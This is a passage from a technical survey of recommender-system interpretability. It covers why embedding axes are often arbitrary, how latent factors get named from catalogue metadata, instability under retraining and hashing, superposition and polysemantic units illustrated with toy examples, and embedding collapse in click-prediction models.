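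*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured the consequences on a task close to matrix factorization, recovering a simple 40 × 40 table from limited measurements. Adam's error was 0.570, versus 0.201 for a version that uses one shared scale for all the numbers. Singh attributes about 30% of that gap to Adam's dependence on the axes. The same symmetry exists inside self-attention, where the model compares items by taking dot products of two sets of learned numbers. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially differed only by a rotation of those numbers, and with Adam they diverged at the first step.

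Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some axes stand out in the list of numbers that a transformer language model passes from block to block. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 units had extreme activations. This was unexpected because each block reads the list and adds to it through weight matrices, which could absorb any rotation. If no axis stood out, the activations should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of extreme values) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

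They suspected Adam but did not prove it. Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same small language model twice in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024). The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed near that value with gradient descent and momentum. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar contrast for GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent, but its gradient descent model also predicted text less well. Caples and Neuhaus trained both of their models to the same loss, so poorer learning can't explain their result.

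An axis with extreme values does not necessarily represent anything. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether axes have meaning, using 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, then measured how strongly the pairs correlated on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes also matched linguistic properties slightly better than random axes did, but the best possible rotation did much better than either. So the axes of these models carry a little meaning, but most of the structure lies in other directions. None of these experiments used a recommender, so the size of the effect in recommenders is uncertain.

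Normalizing an embedding by scaling it to length 1 treats all directions alike. Layer normalization, which transformers use to keep activations in a stable range, does depend on the axes, because it subtracts the average across units and then multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. The effect seems small, since the extreme values remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a version that has no preferred axes.

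### Which recommenders have privileged axes

All four designs described earlier allow negative values in embeddings, and none adds a sparsity penalty. Engineers usually train all four with Adam, as Arviv and colleagues did for matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering. The designs differ mainly in where they use ReLU, and one model can contain units with and without it.

| Activations | Changes that leave the scores alone | What favours particular axes |
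|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization: embeddings | Any shared rotation | Adam |
| LightGCN: embeddings at every layer | Any shared rotation | Adam |
| Neural collaborative filtering: embeddings | Separate rotations for users and items | Adam |
| Neural collaborative filtering: later layers | Reordering and stretching | ReLU, Adam |
| SASRec: numbers passed between blocks | Almost any rotation | Layer normalization, dropout, Adam |
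| SASRec: inside the two-layer networks | Reordering and stretching | ReLU, Adam |

LightGCN only adds and averages embeddings, so a rotation of the starting embeddings carries through to every layer. It has no ReLU, the component most likely to fix the axes. In neural collaborative filtering, the first layer multiplies the embeddings by learned weights, which can undo any rotation. Its embeddings are therefore as arbitrary as those of matrix factorization, even though the units after the first ReLU are not. In SASRec, dropout also influences the axes, because it sets randomly chosen units to zero during training and so acts on one axis at a time. Generative recommenders are transformers too, so the same division between embeddings and units after a nonlinearity should apply to them.

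The studies that scored recommenders' own units mostly examined places where a single axis is least likely to have a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues scored the final user embeddings, and Klenitskiy and colleagues scored the list of numbers that one transformer block passes to the next. Neither study scored the units inside a network that come straight after a ReLU or a similar function. Those units might be easier to name, and we can infer little about them from the low scores.

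### Attempts to name the factors

People have nevertheless tried to name the axes, or latent factors, of matrix factorization models. *Extracting Features from Ratings* (2011) describes two earlier efforts on Netflix film ratings. In one, researchers interpreted the first two coordinates of selected films by hand. In the other, they labeled individual dimensions with names such as "Legendary", "Typical for men", "Romantic" and "NOT Monty Python". The paper proposes a more systematic way to study such dimensions, using MovieLens ratings.

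Such labels can be accurate but unrepresentative, because people looking for nameable dimensions report the ones they can name. *Interactive Movie Recommendation Through Latent Semantic Analysis and Storytelling* (2017) describes this selection explicitly. Its system was meant to show people a map of films, so it scored each dimension for suitability, dropped those that were hard to describe and removed near-duplicates. A later introduction to the field, *Recommender Systems* (2023), concludes that latent factors are "usually not interpretable by eye inspection".

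A factorization can also come with a rule that fixes the axes. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, puts the first axis along the direction that accounts for the most variation in the scores, the second along the direction that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The axes are then normally unique except for their signs, so a label for one refers to something definite. But the direction with the most variation could still mix popularity with several tastes.

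### Training the model again

The axes of an embedding can change meaning when engineers retrain the model, as they did at Netflix. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, compared versions of a transformer recommender trained on data from periods two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity between a user's embeddings in the two versions was 0.013, about what two unrelated embeddings would have. For items, it was 0.042.

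They then converted both versions to the axes given by singular value decomposition, and found the rotation that best lined up the items. The similarity rose to 0.82 for both users and items. The conversion did not change any scores within either version, so most of the original difference lay in the choice and scale of the axes. Such differences are a practical problem for Netflix because other systems take the embeddings as input. Zielnicki and Hsiao give the example of a system that learns from three months of stored data. Its roughly 900 million user embeddings would all need to be recomputed after each retraining.

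Some of the remaining difference may come from the new data. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) removed this factor in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* by training the same matrix factorization models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across runs, because a rotation does not change an item's neighbours. With the most stable of the three methods they tested, runs shared roughly eight of the ten neighbours on LastFM and six on Pinterest (overlaps of 0.73 and 0.45, calculated as shared neighbours divided by all the neighbours in either list).

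The properties of an embedding that rotation doesn't change also vary between runs. Items with few interactions varied most, because training updates their embeddings less often, so they keep more of their random starting values. For a rarely watched film, even the best rotation may not make the embeddings from two runs match.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that image networks, by contrast, matched each other significantly better on their own axes than on rotated ones when they shared a design but were trained from different starting values. These networks apply ReLU throughout, which would help explain why their units recur across training runs. The result supports the idea that instability is a property of units without a ReLU, and that neural networks don't always have arbitrary axes.

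### What a probe can find

A linear probe does not depend on the choice of axes, because its weighted sum of the activations measures how far they extend in one direction. If an engineer rotates the activations and the probe's weights in the same way, the probe's output stays the same. The probe can therefore find a genre in any direction, whereas a search through single units checks only the directions of the axes.

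Klenitskiy and colleagues' probes averaged a correlation of 0.7 with film genres, compared with 0.20 for the best single units, so most of the information about genre doesn't lie along the axes. Arbitrary axes would produce a gap of about this size. If the 64 units were uncorrelated and the direction for a genre were random, the closest axis would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.29 with that direction. The best single unit would then have a correlation of about 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.20 with the genre, which matches the measured average. The units of a real model are correlated, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the result is no evidence that training has aligned this layer's units with genres.

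A different rotation could align some units with genres. However, a layer of 64 units has at most 64 perpendicular axes, and a model may store more than 64 properties by giving them overlapping directions.

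## What is lost when the inputs are user and item IDs

Even if training aligned one unit with horror films, an engineer would still have to recognise them as horror films, and the model's inputs would not help because they are only IDs. Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to give a human explanations in "understandable terms", and say these terms should come from knowledge of the subject. They list the terms researchers use in three fields, but recommendation is not one of them. Researchers explain image networks using patches of the image or visual concepts such as colours and objects. They use words for language models and, in bioinformatics, motifs, which are short patterns that recur in a sequence.

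An image patch is a piece of the network's input, so a researcher can cut it out and look at it. An item ID only points to a row in a table. If an engineer renumbered every film and reordered the rows to match, the recommendations would stay the same. If someone swapped the titles of two films in the catalogue, no activation would change, but anyone interpreting the units would misread them. The information that makes an ID understandable is therefore outside the model, in metadata that a researcher attaches afterwards. A synthesized input has no catalogue entry, so it has no readable form.

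### Names from the catalogue

To name the latents (individual units) of their sparse autoencoders, Wang and colleagues gave Llama a text description of each item. The recommenders had not trained on any of the information in these descriptions, which included genres for MovieLens, artists and tags for LastFM, and cities and business types for Yelp.

The names given to latents depend on the available metadata. One latent from SASRec on Yelp responded to Talula's Garden, Parc and Suraya, three businesses in Philadelphia. Llama named it "fine dining restaurants that serve French-inspired cuisine with a focus on wine", although only Parc had the label "French". The simpler method, which picks out distinctive words, gave "Bars, Parc, Philadelphia". People mostly review places they can get to, so a model that learns from reviews alone is likely to group businesses by city. "Philadelphia" is therefore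 probably the better name, but if the catalogue had no addresses, the name could only have described the cuisine.

Titles can make up for missing labels if they describe the item. All the Amazon groceries had the same category label, but a title like "Betty Crocker Gluten Free Brownie Mix" was enough to identify a latent for gluten-free baking mixes. The title "Notting Hill", however, doesn't reveal that the film is a romantic comedy.

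Wang and colleagues also counted how many of the catalogue's labels appeared word for word in the names the simpler method found and verified.

| Labels | Matrix factorization | SASRec |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens genres | 17 (94%) | 16 (89%) |
| LastFM tags | 61 (11%) | 109 (20%) |
| LastFM artists | 35 (0.6%) | 60 (1.0%) |
| LastFM albums | 125 (1.0%) | 182 (1.4%) |

MovieLens has 18 genres, while LastFM has about 550 tags (inferred from the percentages), and a short list of broad labels is much easier to cover. SASRec's higher coverage on MovieLens therefore doesn't show that it represents film better than music. Exact matching also penalizes long tags. SASRec's names covered 27% of the single-word tags, which implies only about 16% of the longer ones. A tag may be missing because the model doesn't represent that kind of music, or only because the name used different words.

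High coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks. For matrix factorization on MovieLens, the method verified only 14 distinct names, yet the coverage figure includes 17 genres. Some names must have counted toward more than one genre, so 94% coverage does not mean that nearly every genre has its own latent.

Researchers sometimes shorten the list of possible names for latents themselves. Alfasi and colleagues used an Amazon fashion catalogue with 1,051 sub-categories and removed those with fewer than 40 items, which left 500. This made the analysis more stable, but a latent that tracked one of the 551 removed sub-categories could no longer get its correct name.

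### Patterns without a tag

A unit may track something that the catalogue describes only indirectly. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a latent for which animated films accounted for 63% of the strongest activations and films in Japanese for 58%. Because the shares total 121%, at least 21% came from films that were both. The obvious name is "anime", which is not a MovieLens genre. A researcher who had only the genre labels would have called it a mediocre animation detector. Another latent, the best match for "Action", was active mostly on action films but had a low correlation with the genre, probably because it covered only some kinds of action film, which the catalogue did not tag separately.

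Researchers can check some patterns of behaviour without content tags. They can label a popularity latent by calculating popularity from the interaction log, and they can identify a period from release dates, as Arviv and colleagues did when they found latents for films of particular eras. Audiences are harder to identify because few catalogues mark products that appeal to new parents or gift buyers. Fashion catalogues do separate women's clothing from men's, which allowed Alfasi and colleagues to identify latents for women's products.

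The occasion for a purchase is even harder to identify from IDs. Suppose a unit in a grocery recommender responds to charcoal, burger buns, paper plates and insect repellent. Someone who thinks of a barbecue will see one theme, but someone who compares the products' categories will see four unrelated things and call the unit polysemantic. A unit that seems to have no single meaning may have one that the catalogue doesn't label.

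### Shared rows and short-lived items

Models trained on research datasets usually give each item its own embedding. Large platforms often have too many items to do this. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes the advertising system at Meta, where three months of user histories contain more than a billion items. The usual solution is hashing, a fixed rule that assigns every ID to one of a limited number of rows in the embedding table. If a table has 1,000 rows and the rule keeps the last three digits, items 4200 and 5200 both use row 200.

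When two items share a row of the embedding table, they have identical activations in every unit of the embedding, even if one is a horror film and the other a cookery course. Training adjusts the shared row to fit both items' audiences. No rotation or sparse autoencoder applied to that embedding can separate the items, because both are represented by the same numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested tables with an average of three items per row. In such a table, a list of the items that most activate a unit would contain groups of unrelated items with the same score.

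Most items also have little data behind them. At Meta, the most popular 0.1% of ads receive 25% of all impressions (showings of an ad to a user), while the least popular 94.4% share another 25%. Embeddings of rarely seen items keep more of their random starting values. If those values are small, these items seldom reach the top of a unit's list, so the unit's name describes only popular items. If the values are large, rarely seen items can fill the list by chance.

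The noise can also change the recommendations. Gabbolini and colleagues tested matrix factorization on BookCrossing, a dataset with about nine ratings per book. With one training method, two models that differed only in their random starting values had about one book in common in their top-ten lists for the same user. Rotating the embeddings can't cause this, so the models had learned substantially different things. The lists became more stable when each embedding was a weighted sum that included the embeddings of similar users or items. The overlap score described earlier rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with that training method, and to more than 0.5 with the other two.

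Ads are also short-lived. Half of the ads in Meta's system at any given time are gone six days later. New ads take over their rows, and continued training adjusts the rows to suit them. An engineer who names a unit from its top ads may find that most of those ads are gone a week later. Zheng and colleagues found that a model with hashed IDs lost more accuracy on data from two days earlier than a model with a separate row for each ad.

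When an advertiser uploads an exact copy of an ad, the copy gets a new ID and so usually a different row in the embedding table. The model then makes a different prediction for the same picture and text. In one study, adding six inputs derived from the ads' content reduced the average difference between the two predictions by 43%.

Retraining from scratch can change every unit at once, as the earlier comparison of Netflix models showed. Zielnicki and Hsiao designed their alignment to keep the meaning of each dimension fixed, using the first model's axes as the reference for all later models. After four weeks, the average similarity between old and new embeddings was 0.82 for items and 0.75 for users. A name given to an aligned axis could therefore remain usable through several rounds of retraining, although it would slowly become less accurate. The alignment relies on items that appear in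 both models, so it suits a film catalogue better than ads that are replaced every few weeks.

### Whether semantic IDs are easier to read

Some production models don't rely on bare IDs. The inputs to Cheng's ranker for a professional social network include an embedding of each post's text, an embedding of its author and a label for the type of post. Only the label is directly readable, but the text embedding gives the model information about the post's content.

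Semantic IDs, which generative recommenders produce, replace an item's arbitrary number with a code based on its content. In an idealized example from Zheng and colleagues, the first part of the code might stand for food, the first two parts together for pizza, and all three for pizza ads in English. This solves much of the problem with hashing, because items that share a row now have similar content, and a new pizza ad starts with what the model learned from earlier ones.

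The parts of a code are not a readable vocabulary, however. Hadad, Roitman and Shapira (2026), in *Not All Branches Are Equal*, examined four-part codes for Amazon beauty products. They measured the cosine similarity between pairs of products that shared some parts of their codes:

| Parts in common | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Any pair of products | 0.570 |
| Only the first | 0.740 |
| The last three, but not the first | 0.582 |

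If two product codes differed in the first of their four parts, sharing the other three meant almost nothing. Each later part describes only what the earlier parts did not capture, so the number 17 in third place can mean one thing for lipsticks and another for shampoos. If the model has an embedding for "17 in third place", that embedding has to represent both meanings. Hadad and colleagues propose building the codes as a tree in which every branch is a single cluster of similar products. Each branch could then have one name, but someone would still have to read its products' titles to work out that name.

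Even if we knew what a code meant, we still wouldn't know how the model uses it. A generative recommender learns from user behaviour as well as item content, and according to *DiscRec* (2025), the two become entangled inside the model. The paper separates them into two branches and finds that the model shifts from content towards behaviour as it generates an item's code. A unit that responds to pizza ads at the start might therefore respond later to whatever pizza buyers also click on. Gusak and Frolov conclude that semantic IDs work as an interface between catalogue and model but don't yet provide a stable theory of item identity.

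In *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) run each product's description through GPT-2, a small language model, and then through an existing sparse autoencoder whose 24,576 latents already have labels. The product's code is a short list of the latents that are both strongly active on its description and uncommon in the catalogue. One latent was labelled as relating to ammunition and weapons. Of the 78 sports products with this latent in their four-part codes, 77 had text that matched a list of hunting and shooting words, compared with about 12.5% of the whole catalogue.

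The codes also gave the best recommendation results in nine of twelve comparisons. When Luo and colleagues raised the ammunition latent in users' histories, the share of those users' top ten recommendations whose codes included that latent rose by 1.4 percentage points more than after control edits. The effect is small, but it links a readable input to a change in the output. The labels still describe only the text of a product's title, brand, category and price, so a barbecue or an audience of new parents has a label only if the text mentions it. The recommender between the input and output codes is a transformer trained from scratch, and its activations have no labels.

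### Probing a recommender that reads text profiles

A recommender can also take its inputs entirely in words. In a 2024 system by Ramos and colleagues, a language model turns a user's reviews into a short profile, which might mention that the user likes romantic comedies. A second language model predicts the user's rating of an item from the profile and the item's title. Users can read and correct their profiles.

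*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) reproduced the system on Amazon film reviews and examined its activations. The profiles formed clear groups in the final layer, but the groups reflected wording and had no relation to taste. For 1,500 users, the groups matched the main genre in each user's history no better than chance. A linear probe identified that genre with 0.449 accuracy, while always guessing "romance" would have scored 0.530.

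Next they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers and scored 330 films. Predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for every genre, and crime films' share of the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%. To bypass the text, they then added the difference between the average activations for crime and for romance directly to an earlier layer. The probe's estimate that the user preferred crime rose from 6% to 100%, which on its own would suggest that the user's taste had reversed, but the average rank of the crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

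In a test with 25 profiles and 24 films, the profile accounted for 48% of the variation in ratings, mostly by making all of a user's ratings higher or lower. To match films to people, a recommender needs ratings that depend on the combination of profile and film. That combination accounted for only 4% of the variation when the model saw titles alone, and 16% when it also saw descriptions.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. Every training example is a film the user chose and reviewed, so the model can predict ratings well from how generously the user rates and how good the film is, without learning which users like which films. They tested this by having the model rank one film each user had reviewed against 99 the user had not, a test on which chance performance scores 0.5.

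| Model | What it learns to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Rank items | 0.806 |
| Most popular films | No learning | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorization | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Text profiles and titles | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Text profiles, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

When matrix factorization learned from ratings, it did almost as badly as the text model, which supports the explanation. The probing results are also limited in what they can show about text profiles, because a model that barely distinguishes between users' tastes has little information about those tastes in its activations. Mamie and van den Bergh recommend training the same system to rank items, with films the user didn't choose as negative examples. They did not train that version, so their study leaves open whether text profiles would make the activations of a working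 recommender easier to read.

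## Why one unit responds to several unrelated things

Even with complete labels, an engineer could not give every unit a single name, because some units, called polysemantic, respond to things that have nothing in common. The standard example is a unit in an image network that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, which Olah and colleagues described in 2017. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) credits that finding with popularizing the idea of polysemantic units. Dreyer and colleagues later found a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). A unit that responds to ghost stories and slasher films would not be polysemantic, because both are horror.

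The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a model stores 200 features in a layer of 64 units, some directions have to overlap, and some units have to respond to several features. Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, which is the observation that a unit responds to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that many researchers and funders treat the two as the same thing.

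### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to inspect completely. The input *x* is an artificial list of feature values. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

1. It computes *h* = *Wx*. The matrix *W* has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The activations *h* are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.
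2. It computes *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). This takes the dot product of *h* with each feature's direction, adds a learned constant, and applies ReLU.

Together, the two steps give *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with a larger weight on the more important features. Each entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is the dot product of two features' directions. If two directions are perpendicular, the entry is 0 and the features don't affect each other. Otherwise, each feature changes the other's readout whenever it is active, which is called interference.

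A version without the ReLU did not use superposition at any level of sparsity. It represented only the most important features, one per dimension, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones, first by placing two features in opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements. For example, five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

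A calculation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a single unit has to store whether a user likes horror films and whether they like children's films, and each taste occurs independently in a fraction *p* of users. If the model stores horror and ignores children's films, the average squared error is *p*. The model could instead represent horror as 1 and children's films as −1, with one ReLU reading the positive side and another reading the negative side. The readout is then correct for anyone with one taste or neither. A user with both tastes has an activation of 0, so the model misses both. Such users make up *p*² of the total, which gives an error of 2*p*². If each taste occurs in 5% of users, sharing the unit gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for ignoring one taste.

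Sharing is better whenever *p* is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the model guesses the average for the taste it ignores. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because without it even the best readout recovers only half the variation in each taste, however rare the tastes are.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one unit, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of one. The feature whose importance varied got the unit to itself, shared it with the other feature, or was not represented. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because the arrangement with the lowest exact loss switches abruptly at a certain point. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. In the related model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between can share.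 If recommenders work in a similar way, the clearest units should represent common, predictive tastes, and niche tastes should be mixed together or missing.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that superposition probably will, but treats the geometric arrangements as much more doubtful. It also notes that later layers of InceptionV1, an image network, have more polysemantic units. The toy model would predict this, because later layers represent more specific things, which occur less often.

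### Three tastes in two units

Three equally important features in two dimensions have a simple best arrangement, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are a taste for horror, a taste for westerns and a taste for musicals:

- Horror: *f*₁ = (1, 0)
- Westerns: *f*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), or about (−0.5, 0.87)
- Musicals: *f*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), or about (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. The table shows the activations for different users and the outputs the toy model's ReLU would compute from them with no added constant.

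| The user likes | First unit | Second unit | Readout for horror, westerns, musicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Westerns | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Musicals | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Horror and westerns | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Westerns and musicals | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact for a user with one taste, but the single units are much harder to read. An engineer who listed the users with the highest activations in the first unit would find horror fans, and might name the unit "likes horror". Using that name, the engineer would misread the activations (−1, 0) of a user who likes westerns and musicals as the strongest dislike of horror in the table, even though horror plays no part in that user's embedding. A user with a real dislike of horror, stored as −1 times the horror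 direction, would have the same activations, so nobody could distinguish the two users from the activations alone.

Rotating the axes doesn't help, because the three directions stay 120 degrees apart and two axes can't line up with all of them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, and by whether one readout can recover every feature. Two perpendicular tastes rotated by 45 degrees also produce two mixed units, but this isn't superposition under their definition, and rotating the tastes back gives each its own unit again.

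The smallest possible overlap between features depends on how many share the space. If *d* features are represented by unit vectors in *m* dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute dot product of at least √((*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1))). For three features in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.5, which is reached when the vectors are 120 degrees apart. For 500 features in 20 dimensions, it is about 0.22.

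Interference can also spoil recommendations. Suppose the directions for five tastes point to the corners of a pentagon, in the order horror, westerns, musicals, war films and cartoons. If each kind of film has the same direction as the taste for it, a user who likes only horror gets the highest score for horror films. For a user who likes horror and musicals, the dot products are 0.19 for each of those genres and 0.62 for westerns, whose direction lies between theirs, so the model would recommend westerns first. This does little harm if few users have two of the five tastes, or if people who like both horror and musicals usually enjoy westerns too.

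### Mixed units without superposition

Units can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own unit. The axes of an embedding are arbitrary, so feature directions may not line up with them, and a single unit can then respond to several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a layer that has as many units as features but only mixed units.

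Polysemantic units can also arise by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) studied small networks with enough units to give every feature its own. The random starting values sometimes assigned two features to the same unit, and training with either regularization or noise then strengthened the overlap. Dropout, which SASRec uses, is one source of noise. The 2024 review above cites a separate hypothesis that dropout leads to polysemantic units by encouraging redundancy.

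The number of mixed units in a network depends partly on how it was trained, as well as on how many features it has to represent. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting a network with negative bias terms produced more units that respond to a single feature, without increasing the loss, even when the network had fewer units than features.

Chance collisions are most plausible as an explanation for units that follow a ReLU, because those units have fixed axes. Such collisions may also be less common in recommenders than in toy models. If no input contains both features, confusing them does little harm to the network's predictions. But many people like both horror and musicals, and a recommender that confused the two would rank films badly for those people, so training would favor separating the two genres.

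### Features that only seem unrelated

Some units appear polysemantic because the researcher has missed what their inputs have in common. For example, a unit that responds to both charcoal and paper plates may be responding to barbecue supplies. Language models provide better evidence about polysemanticity because researchers can compare many of them and know more about their inputs.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. When they strengthened one feature of a pair, the model's next-word predictions shifted towards the other, and the shift was larger for pairs with more overlap. The effect remained after they controlled for similarity in meaning.

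They then selected overlaps that the two models shared and used them to influence much larger Llama and Gemma models, which also worked. We wouldn't expect separately trained models to share overlaps caused by random starting values, so something in the text that all these models learned from probably produces them. The source is still mostly unknown, since known relations between meanings accounted for only a minority of the shared pairs.

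A unit may also respond to seemingly unrelated things because they share a word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a unit that responds to both lenders and riversides may just be responding to the word "bank". They compared pairs of sentences in nine language models, using 407 words with more than one meaning. Sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more of the same units than sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning.

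Among inputs containing such ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic unit had a word in common. Correcting for this in GPT-2 reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the units that the standard score had flagged. The correction was deliberately conservative, so the true share may be higher, but this evidence suggests that most of the flagged units respond to unrelated things for some other reason.

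Hashed IDs and the later parts of semantic IDs can stand for unrelated items, much like ambiguous words. This ambiguity doesn't arise when each item has its own embedding row. If a unit responds to two unrelated items because they share a hashed row, the cause is the hashing rule rather than a shortage of dimensions.

Overlap can also be useful to the model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in pieces of internet text. Unlike the features in the original toy model, these words tend to occur in groups. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so each word in a group strengthened the readout of the others. ReLUs still filtered out words that weren't present. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from overlap that reflects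 structure in the data.

The things in a user's history also tend to occur together. If horror fans usually watch thrillers, a model can predict better by giving the two tastes overlapping directions. A horror fan's embedding then contains some of the thriller direction. This overlap is useful because collaborative filtering works by making exactly this kind of inference. In the pentagon example, the overlap leads to a bad recommendation when the tastes are unrelated, but to a good one when they go together.

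### Whether recommenders are short of dimensions

The possible causes predict different things about what would help and what would happen after retraining.

| Cause | Could a rotation separate the features? | Would more dimensions help? | Would the same mixture return after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary axes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Superposition | No | Yes | If the data favour that combination |
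| Chance in training | Not always | Somewhat | Rarely |
| Features that only seem unrelated | There is nothing to separate | No | Yes, though perhaps along another axis |

Arbitrary axes are the best-supported explanation in recommenders, based on the retrained Netflix models and the low genre scores of single units in GPTRec. Neither result rules out superposition, because a layer can have both arbitrary axes and overlapping features.

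One argument for superposition is that the catalogue is large relative to the number of dimensions used to represent it. Alfasi and colleagues represented each of 182,207 fashion items in 20 dimensions, a number they describe as "chosen arbitrarily". They kept 500 categories, or 25 per dimension. The data were also extremely sparse, with the log containing only 0.0042% of the possible user–item pairs, or about eight items per user. Since no item had more than eight category labels, a user with eight items could have shown interest in at most 64 categories.

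None of these numbers is a count of the model's features, however. Thousands of items can be different combinations of the same 20 tastes, so they don't need a dimension each. Categories don't need one each either, because categories that apply to many of the same products, such as "dresses" and "women's clothing", can lie in nearly the same direction, and the model may not represent some categories at all. Sparsity in the toy model means that most features are exactly zero for a given input. A sparse log isn't enough to determine whether users' tastes are sparse in this sense, because a user who has bought eight products may still have a preference on price, colour, formality and every other quality the model represents.

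The toy model never used superposition without a ReLU, but this doesn't rule out superposition in matrix factorization and LightGCN, which compute their scores without one. Elhage and colleagues obtained the result for a network that minimizes squared error, whereas the usual ranking loss for recommenders, −ln σ(difference between two scores), isn't linear even when the scores are. The table compares two ways of storing horror, westerns and musicals in two dimensions under this loss, for users who like only one of the three. Every direction the model uses has length 1.

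| Arrangement | Loss for a horror fan | Loss for a western fan | Loss for a musical fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror and westerns perpendicular, musicals dropped | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| All three at 120 degrees | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The overlapping arrangement is better for all three users, even without a ReLU. This example is unusually favourable because a ranking depends only on differences between scores. Three kinds of film have only two independent differences. With more tastes, overlap leads to errors like the one in the pentagon. Superposition is still possible, though, when scores are dot products between embeddings.

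### Embedding collapse

Many recommenders don't use all the dimensions they have, though we would expect them to if a shortage of dimensions caused the mixing. In *On the Embedding Collapse When Scaling Up Recommendation Models*, Guo, Pan and colleagues (2023) examined models that predict clicks from many kinds of input, called fields. Engineers typically give the embeddings in such models only about ten numbers, and making them longer brings little improvement or even hurts performance. Guo and colleagues found that the models barely use most of the added dimensions.

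They measured this with singular values, which show how far a table of embeddings spreads out along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their score, information abundance, is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. Ten equal values give a score of 10, while one value of 10 and nine of 1 give 1.9, which means the embeddings lie close to a single line even though each contains ten numbers. In an enlarged version of DCNv2, a widely used click-prediction model, the trained tables scored far below tables of random numbers.

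Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the way these models combine fields. In a simple version, the model takes the dot product of every pair of embeddings and adds up the results. Each correction to an ad's embedding is then a weighted sum of the embeddings from the other fields. If the device-type field has only three possible values, its embeddings span at most three directions, so it can push the ad's embedding only in those directions. Fields with little variety can therefore limit the variety of the others. In an experiment on artificial data, training against such a field produced a collapsed table.

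The problem persists in newer designs. In *Expand More, Shrink Less*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied RankMixer, a design for large recommenders. They used a related measure called effective rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. In two older models, DCNv2 and xDeepFM, effective rank fell from layer to layer. In RankMixer, it rose slightly whenever the model mixed information between groups of inputs, then fell again in the small networks that followed. On Criteo, a standard dataset for click prediction, effective rank in the last layer was only marginally higher than in the original embeddings. On another dataset, Avazu, the collapse returned.

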